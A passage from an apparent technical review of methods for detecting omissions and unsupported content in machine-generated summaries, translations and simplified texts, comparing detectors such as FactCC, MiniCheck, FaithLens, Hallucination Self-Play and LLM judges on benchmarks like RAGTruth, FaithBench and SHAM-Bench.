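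The importance of a detail is also hard to grade consistently. When two language models graded the same details without a rubric, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.177. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.662, although part of the improvement may come from using a different pair of models and a larger set of details.

### Changing a fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary covers a source fact without searching the summary for it. The method is based on the idea that changing a fact in the source should make the summary less probable if the summary contains that fact.

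1. Someone chooses a fact in the source, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools" doing well.
2. A language model computes ℓ(S | X), the average log-probability of the words in summary S given source X.
3. The method replaces the fact with an alternative, such as "nearly two thirds", to create a changed source X′. The summary stays the same.
4. The model computes the log-probability again, and the difference is Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

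A small Δ, the drop in a summary's score, suggests an omission. To illustrate with invented numbers, the score of a summary that includes "nearly three quarters" might fall from −2.00 to −2.09, so Δ is 0.09. The score of a summary that says only "a large share" might fall from −2.10 to −2.11, so Δ is 0.01. The full method averages Δ over up to three replacements.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which only one summary contained the chosen fact. The AUROC was between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on which of four language models computed the probabilities. The best method that compared only the texts, an NLI model, reached 0.640. With a single replacement, the AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779. It dropped to 0.533 to 0.553 when the replacements came from other examples, so the method responds to the chosen fact.

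However, much of the change in a summary's probability comes from changes in the source's wording. A summary containing "three quarters" may become less probable when those words are replaced in the source, even by a synonym. Karkehabadi and colleagues measured the effect of replacements that kept the meaning and subtracted it from the effect of replacements that changed it. The AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, slightly below that of the NLI model. As with DAE, this sensitivity to wording is a drawback for simplified texts.

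The test set also has problems. An automatic check found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, although excluding them changed the results little (0.749 to 0.821). Some of the omissions are vaguer wordings, such as "lighter alloy" for "titanium". With one replacement, the method did best on quantities (0.888) and less well on qualifications (0.766), the type closest to the leaflet's exception. These groups contain only 20 and 24 pairs. COVERAGE-TRACE also does not determine which facts are worth checking, so it solves at most half of the problem.

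### Learning importance from past summaries

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for omissions in language models' summaries of hospital stays. The system learns what is important from summaries that clinicians wrote for past stays, and it assesses coverage separately.

1. For each of 5,000 past stays, the language model GPT-5-mini labels which sentences in the patient's notes the clinician's summary reflects.
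2. A smaller model learns to predict these labels without seeing the summary.
3. For a new stay, the smaller model ranks the sentences in the notes by importance.
4. A language model checks whether the new summary covers the top 100, and the system reports those it does not cover.

Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with a system in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians reviewed each system's ten highest-ranked candidates for 25 stays, without knowing which system had found them.

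| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | Importance judged by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR was also five to seven times cheaper than a system that used the same language model for both steps. But both clinicians accepted only 28% of its candidates. When at least one clinician rejected a candidate, the reasons included that it was unimportant in 82% of cases and that it was already covered in 37%. Importance therefore seems harder to judge than coverage.

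The advantage in ranking is less clear. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, OmitEHR's model had an AUROC of 0.820 for importance and GPT-5-mini had 0.857, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Nobody knows how many omissions OmitEHR misses, because measuring this would require clinicians to read about 580 sentences per stay. The number could be large, since the 100 top-ranked sentences included, on average, only 52% of the sentences reflected in the clinicians' own summaries, and the system never checks the rest. However, many of those sentences were only loosely related to the summary. When Lin and colleagues trained and tested the model only on directly stated content, the top 100 included 78.5%.

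The system also learns the habits of the clinicians whose work it was trained on, all at one medical centre. If they regularly left out a certain warning, the model will rank it low and is unlikely to report when it is missing. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' summaries may lack important information. An audit by Fox and colleagues suggests that this is a real concern. They compared 98 clinician-written consultation notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of their two collections, 56% of discrepancies were missing facts. Simplification data would be even worse for training, since Newsela's editors often dropped the main clause of a sentence.

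### Omissions in translation

A translation should keep nearly everything in the source, so a detector can treat most missing content as an error. In *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) tested 24 translation metrics on a large set of artificial errors, including 999 omissions and 999 additions. A program created these by removing a random phrase from a source sentence and machine-translating both the full and the shortened versions. One full translation suggests a Danube cruise with stops in interesting cities, or a boat trip on the Erie Canal, while the translation of the shortened sentence has only "a cruise or boat ride along the Erie Canal".

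The shorter translation has an omission when compared with the full source, and the longer translation has an addition when compared with the shortened source. The table, calculated from the published correlations, shows how often some of the metrics scored the correct translation higher.

| Metric | Compares the translation with | Additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | 87% | 72% |
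| BERTScore | reference | 94% | 88% |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 67% | 90% |
| COMET-QE | source | 23% | 70% |
| UniTE-src | source | 64% | 97% |
| Average of all 24 | | 65% | 86% |

Most metrics detected omissions more easily than additions, the opposite of support checks. These metrics estimate how well two whole texts match, so missing content can lower the score, just as deletions lowered the similarity scores of simplified sentences. BLEU did better on additions, as expected of a precision-based score.

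But the high scores for omissions may partly reflect a preference for longer translations. A metric that always scored the longer translation higher would get every omission right and every addition wrong. COMET-QE partly shows this pattern.

Newer metrics still miss some errors. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on 1,031 pairs of translations that differed by one error, such as a missing subject or object. The metrics included COMET-22, XCOMET, MetricX24 and GEMBA, which prompts a language model. MetricX24 did best overall, but every metric had blind spots. In one pair, "Zi Lu then said to the family" becomes "Then said to the family". A metric could lower the score for bad English without detecting that the speaker is missing. Dropping the leaflet's exception, by contrast, leaves the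 English grammatical.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that automatic metrics for translation mostly agree with human judgement but are poor at capturing which words matter most in a sentence.

Another approach links each source word to its counterpart in the translation. Words without a link may indicate omissions. In long documents, however, repeated names and common words create false links. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, reduced the average alignment error rate from 0.412 to 0.326 by searching for links only in passages with similar meaning. This also improved the evaluation of coverage in translated documents.

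### Synthetic and real omissions

Most of these tests use omissions that researchers created on purpose. *Automatic Detection of Omissions in Translations* (1996) noted that a perfectly valid test would need a real translator's omissions, but it used simulated ones placed at random. *XQ-MEval* (2026) still creates omissions by prompting a language model to delete an important phrase.

*As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022), the source of the program that Amrhein and colleagues used for ACES, measures how much this matters. It compares two detectors on synthetic omissions and on omissions that professional translators marked in the study by Freitag and colleagues. One detector was trained on synthetic errors. The other deletes phrases from the source and checks whether the translation becomes more probable, which suggests that the translation omitted the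 deleted phrase. The table gives the percentage of sentences with omissions that each detector found.

| Detector and languages | Synthetic omissions | Real omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, English–German | 96.6 | 6.1 |
| Trained, Chinese–English | 68.0 | 9.4 |
| Probability-based, English–German | 98.6 | 18.8 |
| Probability-based, Chinese–English | 92.0 | 62.0 |

Synthetic omissions are poor substitutes for real ones, at least for training. The program removes a whole phrase and leaves the rest of the translation unchanged, whereas a real omission can be a single word in a restructured sentence. One German translation, for example, omitted "drug" from the UK's "medical drug supply". ACES also contains equal numbers of omissions and additions, but real omissions were far more common than real additions. They occurred in 10% of the English–German sentences and 18% of the Chinese–English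 ones, compared with 3% and 2% for additions.

Medical notes also differ in that they often repeat facts. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the researchers' checks, mostly because the fact remained somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. When a full restatement remained, the rule that flags missing critical facts caught none of 57 omissions. A reader of the whole note could still find these facts, but usually under a different heading.

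Fox and colleagues also ran this rule on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. It flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission, up from 25% on the synthetic test. But it also flagged 22% of the notes in which an earlier audit had confirmed no errors, up from 3%. Real notes usually lacked several facts, which made both kinds of flag more likely. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed.

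## Training a model to detect faithfulness errors

FactCC and DAE, which were developed for summaries, did poorly on simplified sentences, so Devaraj and colleagues also trained their own detectors on their annotations of simplified text. These worked moderately well for deletions and badly for substitutions. Researchers have since found better ways to produce training examples, though not for every type of error.

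### Three classifiers for simplified text

Devaraj and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, separately for each type of error. Each classifier reads a sentence and its simplification and predicts a severity of 0, 1 or 2. For training, the researchers collected labels for another 1,004 pairs from Wikilarge, Newsela and the outputs of Access and T5, and they used their earlier annotations as the test set. The table shows the number of real training examples for each label and the classifier's F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

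| Category | Severity 0: examples | F1 | Severity 1: examples | F1 | Severity 2: examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 413 | 84.2 | 356 | 57.1 | 204 | 52.1 |
| Insertion | 823 | 87.9 | 104 | 36.6 | 40 | 30.4 |
| Substitution | 810 | 82.7 | 110 | 19.8 | 33 | 9.5 |

The classifiers recognise error-free pairs well and severe errors much less well. Part of the gap between error types arises because F1 is harder to raise when errors are rare. A classifier that gave every pair severity 2 would have perfect recall and a precision of p, the share of pairs that really have severity 2, so its F1 would be 2p/(1 + p). If severe errors are as common in the test set as in the training data, this baseline is about 35 for deletion, 8 for insertion and 7 for substitution. The insertion classifier scores 30.4, well above its baseline, so it has learned something useful, but the substitution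 classifier scores 9.5, barely above its own.

### Ten thousand artificial errors

Even these results required artificial data. Without it, the F1 for severity 1, severity 2 or both was close to 0 for insertion and substitution. Devaraj and colleagues generated about 10,000 artificial errors of these two types by editing source sentences:

- **Insertions.** A program replaces a name with a pronoun or removes a phrase, then swaps the two texts. For example, it shortens "The shelter in Leeds houses 100 cats" to "The shelter houses 100 cats". The short sentence becomes the source and the long one the output, so "in Leeds" is now an insertion.
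- **Changed numbers.** The program replaces a number with a random one of similar size, such as 99 with 74.
- **Negation.** It negates an auxiliary verb, turning "was" into "was not".
- **Masking.** It hides some words and has BERT fill the gaps, choosing a less probable word instead of the most probable one.

The insertion and substitution classifiers were trained first on the artificial errors and then on the real ones. The deletion classifier was trained only on real examples, which were more plentiful for deletions.

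The program also used crude rules to assign a severity to each artificial error. It gave every negation severity 1, although negating a sentence usually reverses its main idea. It gave an inserted phrase severity 1 if the two texts had a BERTScore between 0.6 and 0.8, and severity 2 if the score was between 0.2 and 0.4. It discarded all other insertions, including short but crucial phrases that left the score above 0.8.

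The training examples of severe substitutions were all made by masking every fifth word and filling each gap with BERT's fifth-ranked prediction, which scatters odd words throughout the sentence. Real substitutions can look different, as in the output where the anniversary of a village "was renamed". A classifier trained on these artificial examples may learn to detect sentences with many odd words, which could be one reason for the F1 of 9.5.

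### Rare errors and expensive labels

A classifier trained on so few severe errors is exposed to little of their variety. Devaraj and colleagues repeated the rarer examples in training until every severity was equally common, but repeating the same 33 severe substitutions adds no variety. They also set aside a fifth of the data, including about seven severe substitutions, to choose the best version of each classifier.

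More annotation would help, but slowly. At the rate in this training set, workers would have to label about 29,000 sentence pairs to find 1,000 severe substitutions. With three workers per pair, that means 87,000 judgements for each type of error.

Insertion and substitution had similar numbers of examples but very different scores, so the number of examples does not fully explain the scores. Insertions may be easier to recognise because they leave words in the output that have no counterpart in the source. The annotators also agreed much less on substitutions than on insertions. Unreliable labels make a classifier harder to train, and they lower its measured score even when its predictions are right.

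When Kryściński and colleagues built FactCC in 2019, they tried to crowdsource labels, but agreement between annotators was too low. They instead labelled 1,434 summary sentences themselves and used them only for development and testing. They also cite a study by Falke and colleagues in which agreement (kappa) reached 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example.

A detector can make annotation faster. Kryściński and colleagues built a second version of FactCC that highlights the suspicious words in a summary and the relevant passage in the source. With highlights, crowd workers needed 178 seconds per example instead of 225, and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.16 to 0.25. Agreement of 0.25 is still low, and some of the increase may have come from workers all seeing the same highlights, correct or not.

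### Errors made by rules

Artificial errors are easy to generate, so FactCC's training set contains about a million examples. A program took sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles and swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed a negation. In one case, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The program also translated sentences into another language and back to give the model examples of faithful rewording. It duplicated or deleted random words in both kinds of example so that the model would not learn to treat clumsy wording alone as an error.

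FactCC's balanced accuracy on real summary sentences was 74%. The same model trained on general entailment or fact-checking data reached only about 52%, so training on artificial errors helped. But most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to generate by rule. One real summary described "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41", but in the article Parler is the man's mother. Randomly swapping names will rarely produce this kind of confusion between two people in the same story.

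Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared how well detectors find artificial and real errors. They created artificial errors with FactCC's rules and with a second method, which takes a model's tenth-best paraphrase of a summary and labels any new information as an error, because new information in such a poor paraphrase is likely to be wrong. They trained several detectors, including versions of DAE, on each kind of data and tested them on unseen artificial errors and on real summaries. The table shows the range of balanced accuracy in per cent.

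| Training data | Unseen artificial errors | Real CNN/DailyMail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made by rules | 94–96 | 72–77 | 51–54 |
| Poor paraphrases | 91–98 | 64–72 | 52–54 |

A detector can thus recognise nearly all the errors its developers invented and still perform at chance level on real ones. Goyal and Durrett inspected the errors by hand to find out why. In XSum summaries by BART, a language model, 60% of errors came from adding new information. In CNN/DailyMail summaries, most errors came from compressing or merging sentences. One such summary placed two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's rules produce few errors of either kind.

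Human labels worked better. Trained on 2,000 labelled XSum summaries, DAE scored 78.7 on XSum, although the best detector trained this way scored 55.9 on CNN/DailyMail. The form of the labels also mattered. DAE learned from the exact words that annotators had marked as unsupported, while a detector that learned only whether each summary was faithful scored 65.6. The classifiers for simplified text had the same limitation, since their labels gave a severity for the whole sentence pair without showing where the error was.

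An imperfect detector can still be useful in training. Goyal and Durrett used DAE to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries, then trained a summarisation model to ignore those words. Seven people judged whether each summary was factual for 50 articles. On average, 46.5% of them said the new model's summary was factual, compared with 37.4% for a model trained on all the words. The same approach might reduce the insertions that simplification systems learn from Newsela.

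### Examples written by language models

Language models can produce more varied training examples than rules can. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, used GPT-4 for this. One of their two methods starts from a claim written by a person and builds documents around it:

1. A language model splits the claim into individual facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
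3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If a check confirms that the rest does not support the fact, this document becomes an example of missing support.

Suppose the claim is "The shelter is older than the town hall". The two sentences could be "The shelter opened in 1950" and "The town hall opened in 1962". Without the second one, a reader can no longer tell whether the claim is true.

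The second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and a program then removes the passage's sentences one at a time. After each removal, GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary the passage still supports.

Both methods change the source but not the claim, so the same claim can appear with a source that supports it and one that does not. A detector therefore has to compare the two texts and cannot succeed by relying on strange wording in the claim, as it could with many of the older artificial errors.

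MiniCheck was trained on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 existing entailment examples. Its balanced accuracy was 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten collections of human-labelled texts. GPT-4 reached 75.3%, but running it on the test set cost $107, compared with $0.24 for MiniCheck. AlignScore, trained on 4.7 million examples, reached 70.4%. These 2024 figures are not comparable with the newer scores below, which use a different measure and a cleaned version of the benchmark.

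MiniCheck's new training examples mostly teach a model to notice claims that have no support in the source, such as insertions. They contain few direct contradictions, such as a changed number. This hardly affected the results because, as *MiniCheck* notes, contradictions were also rare in the benchmark.

### A generator that adapts to the detector

MiniCheck's training examples stay the same as the detector improves. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang et al., 2026) argues that fixed examples soon become too easy to teach the detector anything. In its method, one copy of a language model generates errors while another learns to detect them. Training runs in rounds, each with two stages.

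In the first stage, only the generator learns. It receives a question and some passages, with instructions to write a plausible but wrong answer. The detector then examines the answer ten times, and its verdict can vary because it chooses its words partly at random. If r is the share of attempts in which it finds the error, the generator's reward is

reward = 1 − r if r > 0, and 0 if r = 0.

An error that the detector finds once in ten attempts earns a reward of 0.9, and one that it finds nine times in ten earns 0.1. An error that it never finds earns no reward, because the detector could not learn from it. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write answers with high rewards.

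In the second stage, the researchers train the detector while keeping the generator fixed. They select the generator's most useful errors and mix them with faithful answers from the original model. The detector receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The next round starts with the improved detector, so the generator has to produce errors that are harder to detect.

The method still needs some human labels at the start. Yang and colleagues first trained the detector on RAGTruth, a collection of texts in which people marked unsupported words. One version of the detector writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. To train it, they had the original model write several chains of reasoning for each text and kept those that found all the marked errors.

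### Checks on the generator's answers

The reward has a loophole. If the generator writes a faithful answer, the detector will rarely flag it, and one false alarm in ten attempts earns the generator 0.9. The detector would then train on faithful answers labelled as errors. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues reward an answer only if it passes at least one of two tests:

- The correct answer, which the question dataset provides, is missing from the response.
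- The response mentions a name or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

This created another loophole, because a vague answer or a refusal also lacks the correct answer. For example, the generator could answer a question about when a certain English chemist died by saying that he was active in the mid-19th century. Answers like this get a reward of −1.

Yang and colleagues tested the checks on 500 questions and read ten of the resulting answers for each setup.

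| Setup | Real errors among ten answers | Answers kept for training |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 9 | 91 |
| No penalty for vague answers | 7 | 277 |
| No tests for real errors | 0 | 500 |

Without the two tests, the generator earned an average reward of 1.0 for answers that contained no errors. With ten attempts, the formula allows at most 0.9, so this experiment may have used a slightly different reward. Ten answers are too few to show that the penalty for vague answers improved quality, since 9 and 7 could differ by chance, but the difference between 9 and 0 is too large to be due to chance.

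The checks also limit the method to tasks with a known answer that a program can look for, such as question answering. Summarisation and simplification have no such answer, which may be why the generator was trained only on questions.

### Results with a fixed and an adapting generator

On RAGTruth, three rounds raised the reasoning detector's average F1 from 70.1 to 74.3, about the same as GPT-4o's 74.5. Most of the gain came from texts written from structured data, where F1 rose from 72.2 to 81.4. On summaries, it rose only from 68.5 to 70.5. A simpler detector without written reasoning, trained directly on RAGTruth's human labels, did better overall. One round raised its F1 from 78.9 to 80.5.

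Yang and colleagues repeated the training with a fixed generator to test whether the generator needs to adapt. The table shows the average macro-F1 on the cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, which now has eleven collections.

| Generator | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

After one round, the fixed generator was almost as good as the adapting one. A second round with the fixed generator made the detector much worse, although the amount of training was the same, especially on XSum, where the score fell from 76.7 to 58.1. The adapting generator added only 1.9 points in two rounds, and on the benchmark's RAGTruth texts the score fell from 93.5 to 88.1. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that repeated training on the same kind of error can do harm than that adaptation brings large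 gains.

### Selecting examples for FaithLens

Careful selection of existing examples has worked even better. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an eight-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama to give a verdict on a claim and explain it. They started with 52,000 examples from public datasets, some of them made by methods similar to MiniCheck's. For the first stage of training, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote a chain of reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each example. Three filters then removed the less useful ones:

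- **Correct labels.** The larger model's verdict has to match the label in the dataset.
- **Useful explanations.** The explanation has to make the untrained Llama model more confident in the correct label.
- **Variety.** The researchers group the examples by meaning and pick the most central one from each group. They keep an example only if showing it to Llama makes the correct label more likely for at least half of these central examples.

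The third filter is there because the first one tends to keep easy examples, on which the larger model is usually right.

In the second stage, FaithLens writes several explanations and verdicts for each claim and is trained on them with reinforcement learning. It earns one point for a correct verdict, one for the correct format, and one if an untrained Llama model reaches the correct verdict after reading the explanation. The last point does not directly test whether the explanation is accurate, and an explanation that does little more than state the verdict might also earn it.

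Si and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the average macro-F1 on the eleven collections and HoVer, a set of claims that require facts from several documents.

| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 56.3 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 |
| Without any filters | 81.2 |
| Without the filter for correct labels | 83.5 |
| Without the filter for variety | 85.0 |
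| Without the filter for explanations | 85.8 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 82.6 |

The filters reduced the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000 and still improved the score by 5.2 points, so more artificial examples are not necessarily better for this task. Many older metrics rely on breaking each claim into separate facts before checking it, but doing this with FaithLens raised the score only from 86.4 to 86.6.

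### Scores on the cleaned benchmark

The published averages are 86.4 for FaithLens, 86.1 for OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 and 84.4 for Hallucination Self-Play. Only the first two include HoVer, so the table below leaves it out for every system. The table also adds the scores for the two collections of news summaries.

| Detector | Average of eleven collections | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
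| FaithLens | 86.8 | 84.9 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 72.7 |
| Hallucination Self-Play, round 2 | 84.4 | 71.4 | 78.5 |
| MiniCheck, a larger version | 81.2 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| AlignScore | 75.8 | 45.7 | 68.0 |

The gap of 0.4 points between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, but checking about 1,200 examples cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Hallucination Self-Play scores 2.4 points below FaithLens with a model half the size, and most of that gap comes from a few collections, above all CNN/DailyMail. Unlike FaithLens, which learned from DeepSeek-V3.2, the smaller model did not learn from a leading language model, but its first training examples contained reasoning written by a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-7B.

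### Which errors the new detectors cover

In 2022, Devaraj and colleagues concluded that errors were difficult to detect even with artificial training data. That conclusion now looks too pessimistic for checking whether a source supports a statement. Small models have become about as good at this as a large general model, and most of their training examples needed no new human labels.

However, the new scores are not directly comparable with the F1 of 9.5 for severe substitutions. Macro-F1 also reflects performance on faithful texts, and even the 2022 classifiers scored above 80 on pairs without errors. Those classifiers also had to distinguish minor errors from severe ones, while the new detectors produce only a yes-or-no label. None of the benchmark's eleven collections contains simplified text.

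The evidence is strongest for insertions, because the benchmark mainly tests for unsupported statements. It is much weaker for substitutions. The benchmark does not report results by type of error, and if contradictions are still as rare as in the 2024 version, a detector could miss many changed numbers and still score well. Si and colleagues list the lack of error types as a limitation and explain that existing datasets do not share a set of categories.

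The scores do not measure deletions. Si and colleagues count a claim as faithful if a reader would agree that it is true according to the document, so the leaflet without its warning about kidney disease would pass. Hallucination Self-Play goes further and excludes deletions, because its penalty for vague answers removes responses whose only fault is leaving out the requested information. The 2022 classifiers detected deletions better than any other error type, but the new detectors do not check for them.

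## Language models as judges

A general language model can also detect errors without training on labelled ones. This LLM judge receives the source, the output and written instructions on what counts as an error, so a developer can change what it checks for by rewriting the instructions.

### How the instructions define an error

The judge's answer usually takes one of three forms:

- A verdict. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, asked whether an output contains a claim that the source contradicts or does not support. The judge chooses yes or no and gives a probability.
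- A score. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, asked for a grade from 1 to 5 and a list of the wrong claims, each with a correction and a short reason.
- Marked spans. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, asked for the exact words that the source does not support. In one example from their instructions, a woman boards a train with a ticket that shows no destination, but the output has her getting off a train with a ticket to Copenhagen. The correct answer lists "got off" and "Copenhagen".

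A judge that can only mark words in the output cannot report omissions. Another example in Huang and Lane's instructions is a summary of an article about late-night buses. The summary does not mention how the city will pay for them, and the correct answer is an empty list.

Kochelka and colleagues' judge does lower the grade for missing facts, but its grades depend more on the form of an error than on the harm it could do. If it graded simplifications of the earlier leaflet, one that left out the warning about kidney disease would get 4 out of 5, because the rubric allows one omitted claim at that grade. One that changed "twice a day" to "three times a day" would also get a 4, because it has a single wrong value. One that told patients with kidney disease they can take the tablets would get a 2, the grade for a contradiction.

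Instructions can be stricter for a particular use. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) counts a finding as faithful only if its condition, location, severity and certainty all match the original report, so changing "possible fracture" to "fracture" is an error.

The choice of instructions also affects accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with three published sets of instructions. The model's balanced accuracy on summaries from RAGTruth ranged from 75.7% to 85.1%. The lowest figure came from checking a list of separate claims instead of the whole summary, so the instructions differed in more than wording.

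### Summaries on which detectors disagree

Some of the lowest published figures for judges come from FaithBench, which Bao and colleagues released in 2024. Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, marked spans in 660 summaries by ten language models. They used three labels:

- unwanted, for content that contradicts the source, or that is neither supported by it nor factual
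- benign, for content that the source does not support but that readers would accept, for example because it is common knowledge
- questionable, for content that some people would call a hallucination and others would not

Each summary gets the worst label among its spans, with benign as the mildest and unwanted as the worst. A summary with four benign spans and one unwanted span therefore counts as unwanted. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes this as standard practice.

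To test detectors, Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as unfaithful and all others as faithful. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, was 57.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, 56.3% for GPT-4o, 55.0% for the best version of MiniCheck and 44.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Bao and colleagues chose difficult summaries, so these figures do not describe ordinary ones. They ran five detectors, including judges based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on a larger collection and kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries.

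Choosing texts in this way pushes scores towards 50%. Suppose two detectors give opposite verdicts on every text. If one has sensitivity s and false alarm rate f, the other has sensitivity 1 − s and false alarm rate 1 − f. Their balanced accuracies are

(s + 1 − f)/2 and (1 − s + f)/2,

which always average 50%, however well the detectors do on other texts. The effect is weaker with five detectors that disagree only in part.

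Selection explains only part of the low scores, since GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck were not used in it and still scored below 58%. Unclear labels are another reason. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.748 for summaries labeled consistent or unwanted, but only 0.58 when benign and questionable ones were included. When Tamber and colleagues tested GPT-4o on only the clear cases in a slightly larger version of FaithBench, its balanced accuracy was 62.5%. With the same instructions, it reached 85.1% on the RAGTruth summaries.

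### Judges that receive annotated examples

Tamber and colleagues also tried to improve the judge. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so their method, FaithJudge, gives the judge nine of them as examples when it assesses the tenth. Each example includes the annotators' marked spans and labels.

With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on the clear cases. The best result without examples, also from o3-mini, was 68.8%. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%).

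The table shows o3-mini's balanced accuracy, in per cent, on a wider range of texts. Here, benign and questionable FaithBench summaries also count as unfaithful.

| Texts | Instructions only | With annotated examples |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries | 65.2 | 77.6 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| RAGTruth answers to questions | 81.6 | 85.4 |
| RAGTruth texts from structured data | 75.1 | 85.1 |

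More examples raised the judge's sensitivity and increased false alarms only slightly, but the judge still flagged too few summaries. The benefit also depends on the model. On the clear cases, examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from at most 65.9% to 79.5%, while the small model Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 61%.

FaithJudge needs human annotations of other outputs from the same source, so it can test new models on a fixed set of articles but can't check a summary of a new document. Some of the gain may also come from repeated errors. Some FaithBench passages combine facts about two unrelated people with the same profession to make models confuse them. If several of the nine examples contain this confusion, the judge only has to recognise it in the tenth summary. An error that appears in none of the examples would probably be harder to find.

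### A test across six tasks

FaithBench covers only summaries. In October 2026, Huang and Lane combined it with five other human-annotated collections to make SHAM-Bench. Its 6,461 examples cover summaries, translations, biographies, descriptions of structured data, and answers to questions with or without a supporting text. For biographies and questions without a supporting text, GPT-5 retrieved one for the detectors to use. Summaries make up 56% of the examples, and more than half of them come from systems older than today's language models.

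Huang and Lane score detectors word by word, calculating precision and recall from the marked words. In one summary, GPT-5-mini marked every word the annotators had marked, but three times as many words as they did overall. Its precision was 1/3 and its recall was 1, for a span F1 of 0.5. The same answer had a sentence F1 of 1, because sentence F1 measures only whether the detector picked the right sentences.

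The table shows the average span F1 for each task. LettuceDetect and the Llama 2 detector were trained on RAGTruth's human labels, while PsiloQA and FAVA were trained on synthetic examples. GPT-5-mini received only instructions.

| Detector | Questions without text | Questions with text | Structured data | Biographies | Summaries | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.402 | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.498 |
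| Llama 2, RAGTruth | 0.367 | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.354 | 0.469 | 0.398 | 0.518 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.324 | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.198 | 0.541 | 0.382 | 0.482 |
| FAVA | 0.319 | 0.696 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.411 | 0.381 |
| PsiloQA | 0.338 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.216 | 0.239 |

GPT-5-mini had the most even results and came second on average. It had the highest average sentence F1, at 0.691. LettuceDetect and the Llama 2 detector both reached 0.638, MiniCheck 0.632 and AlignScore 0.595.

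The Llama 2 detector has the best span average mainly because all the examples in two of the six tasks (questions with a text, and structured data) come from RAGTruth. It depends heavily on familiar data, scoring 0.835 on summaries from RAGTruth but 0.323 on those from FaithBench and 0.357 on the older ones.

One reason is that trained detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. Most summaries in RAGTruth's training set contain few or no errors, and the Llama 2 detector trained on it marked few words even in collections with many errors. In PsiloQA, by contrast, 96% of the training examples contain errors. The detector trained on PsiloQA marked 99% of the wrong words in the biographies, but only 24% of the words it marked were wrong. About 23% of all the words in the biographies were wrong, so the detector marked nearly every word.

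When errors are rare, the scoring favours detectors that mark little, because an example without errors appears to score 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. A small OLMo model that left most errors unmarked scored 0.670 on questions with a supporting text, higher than GPT-5-mini at 0.603. High scores on the RAGTruth tasks therefore come only partly from finding errors.

### The effect of reasoning

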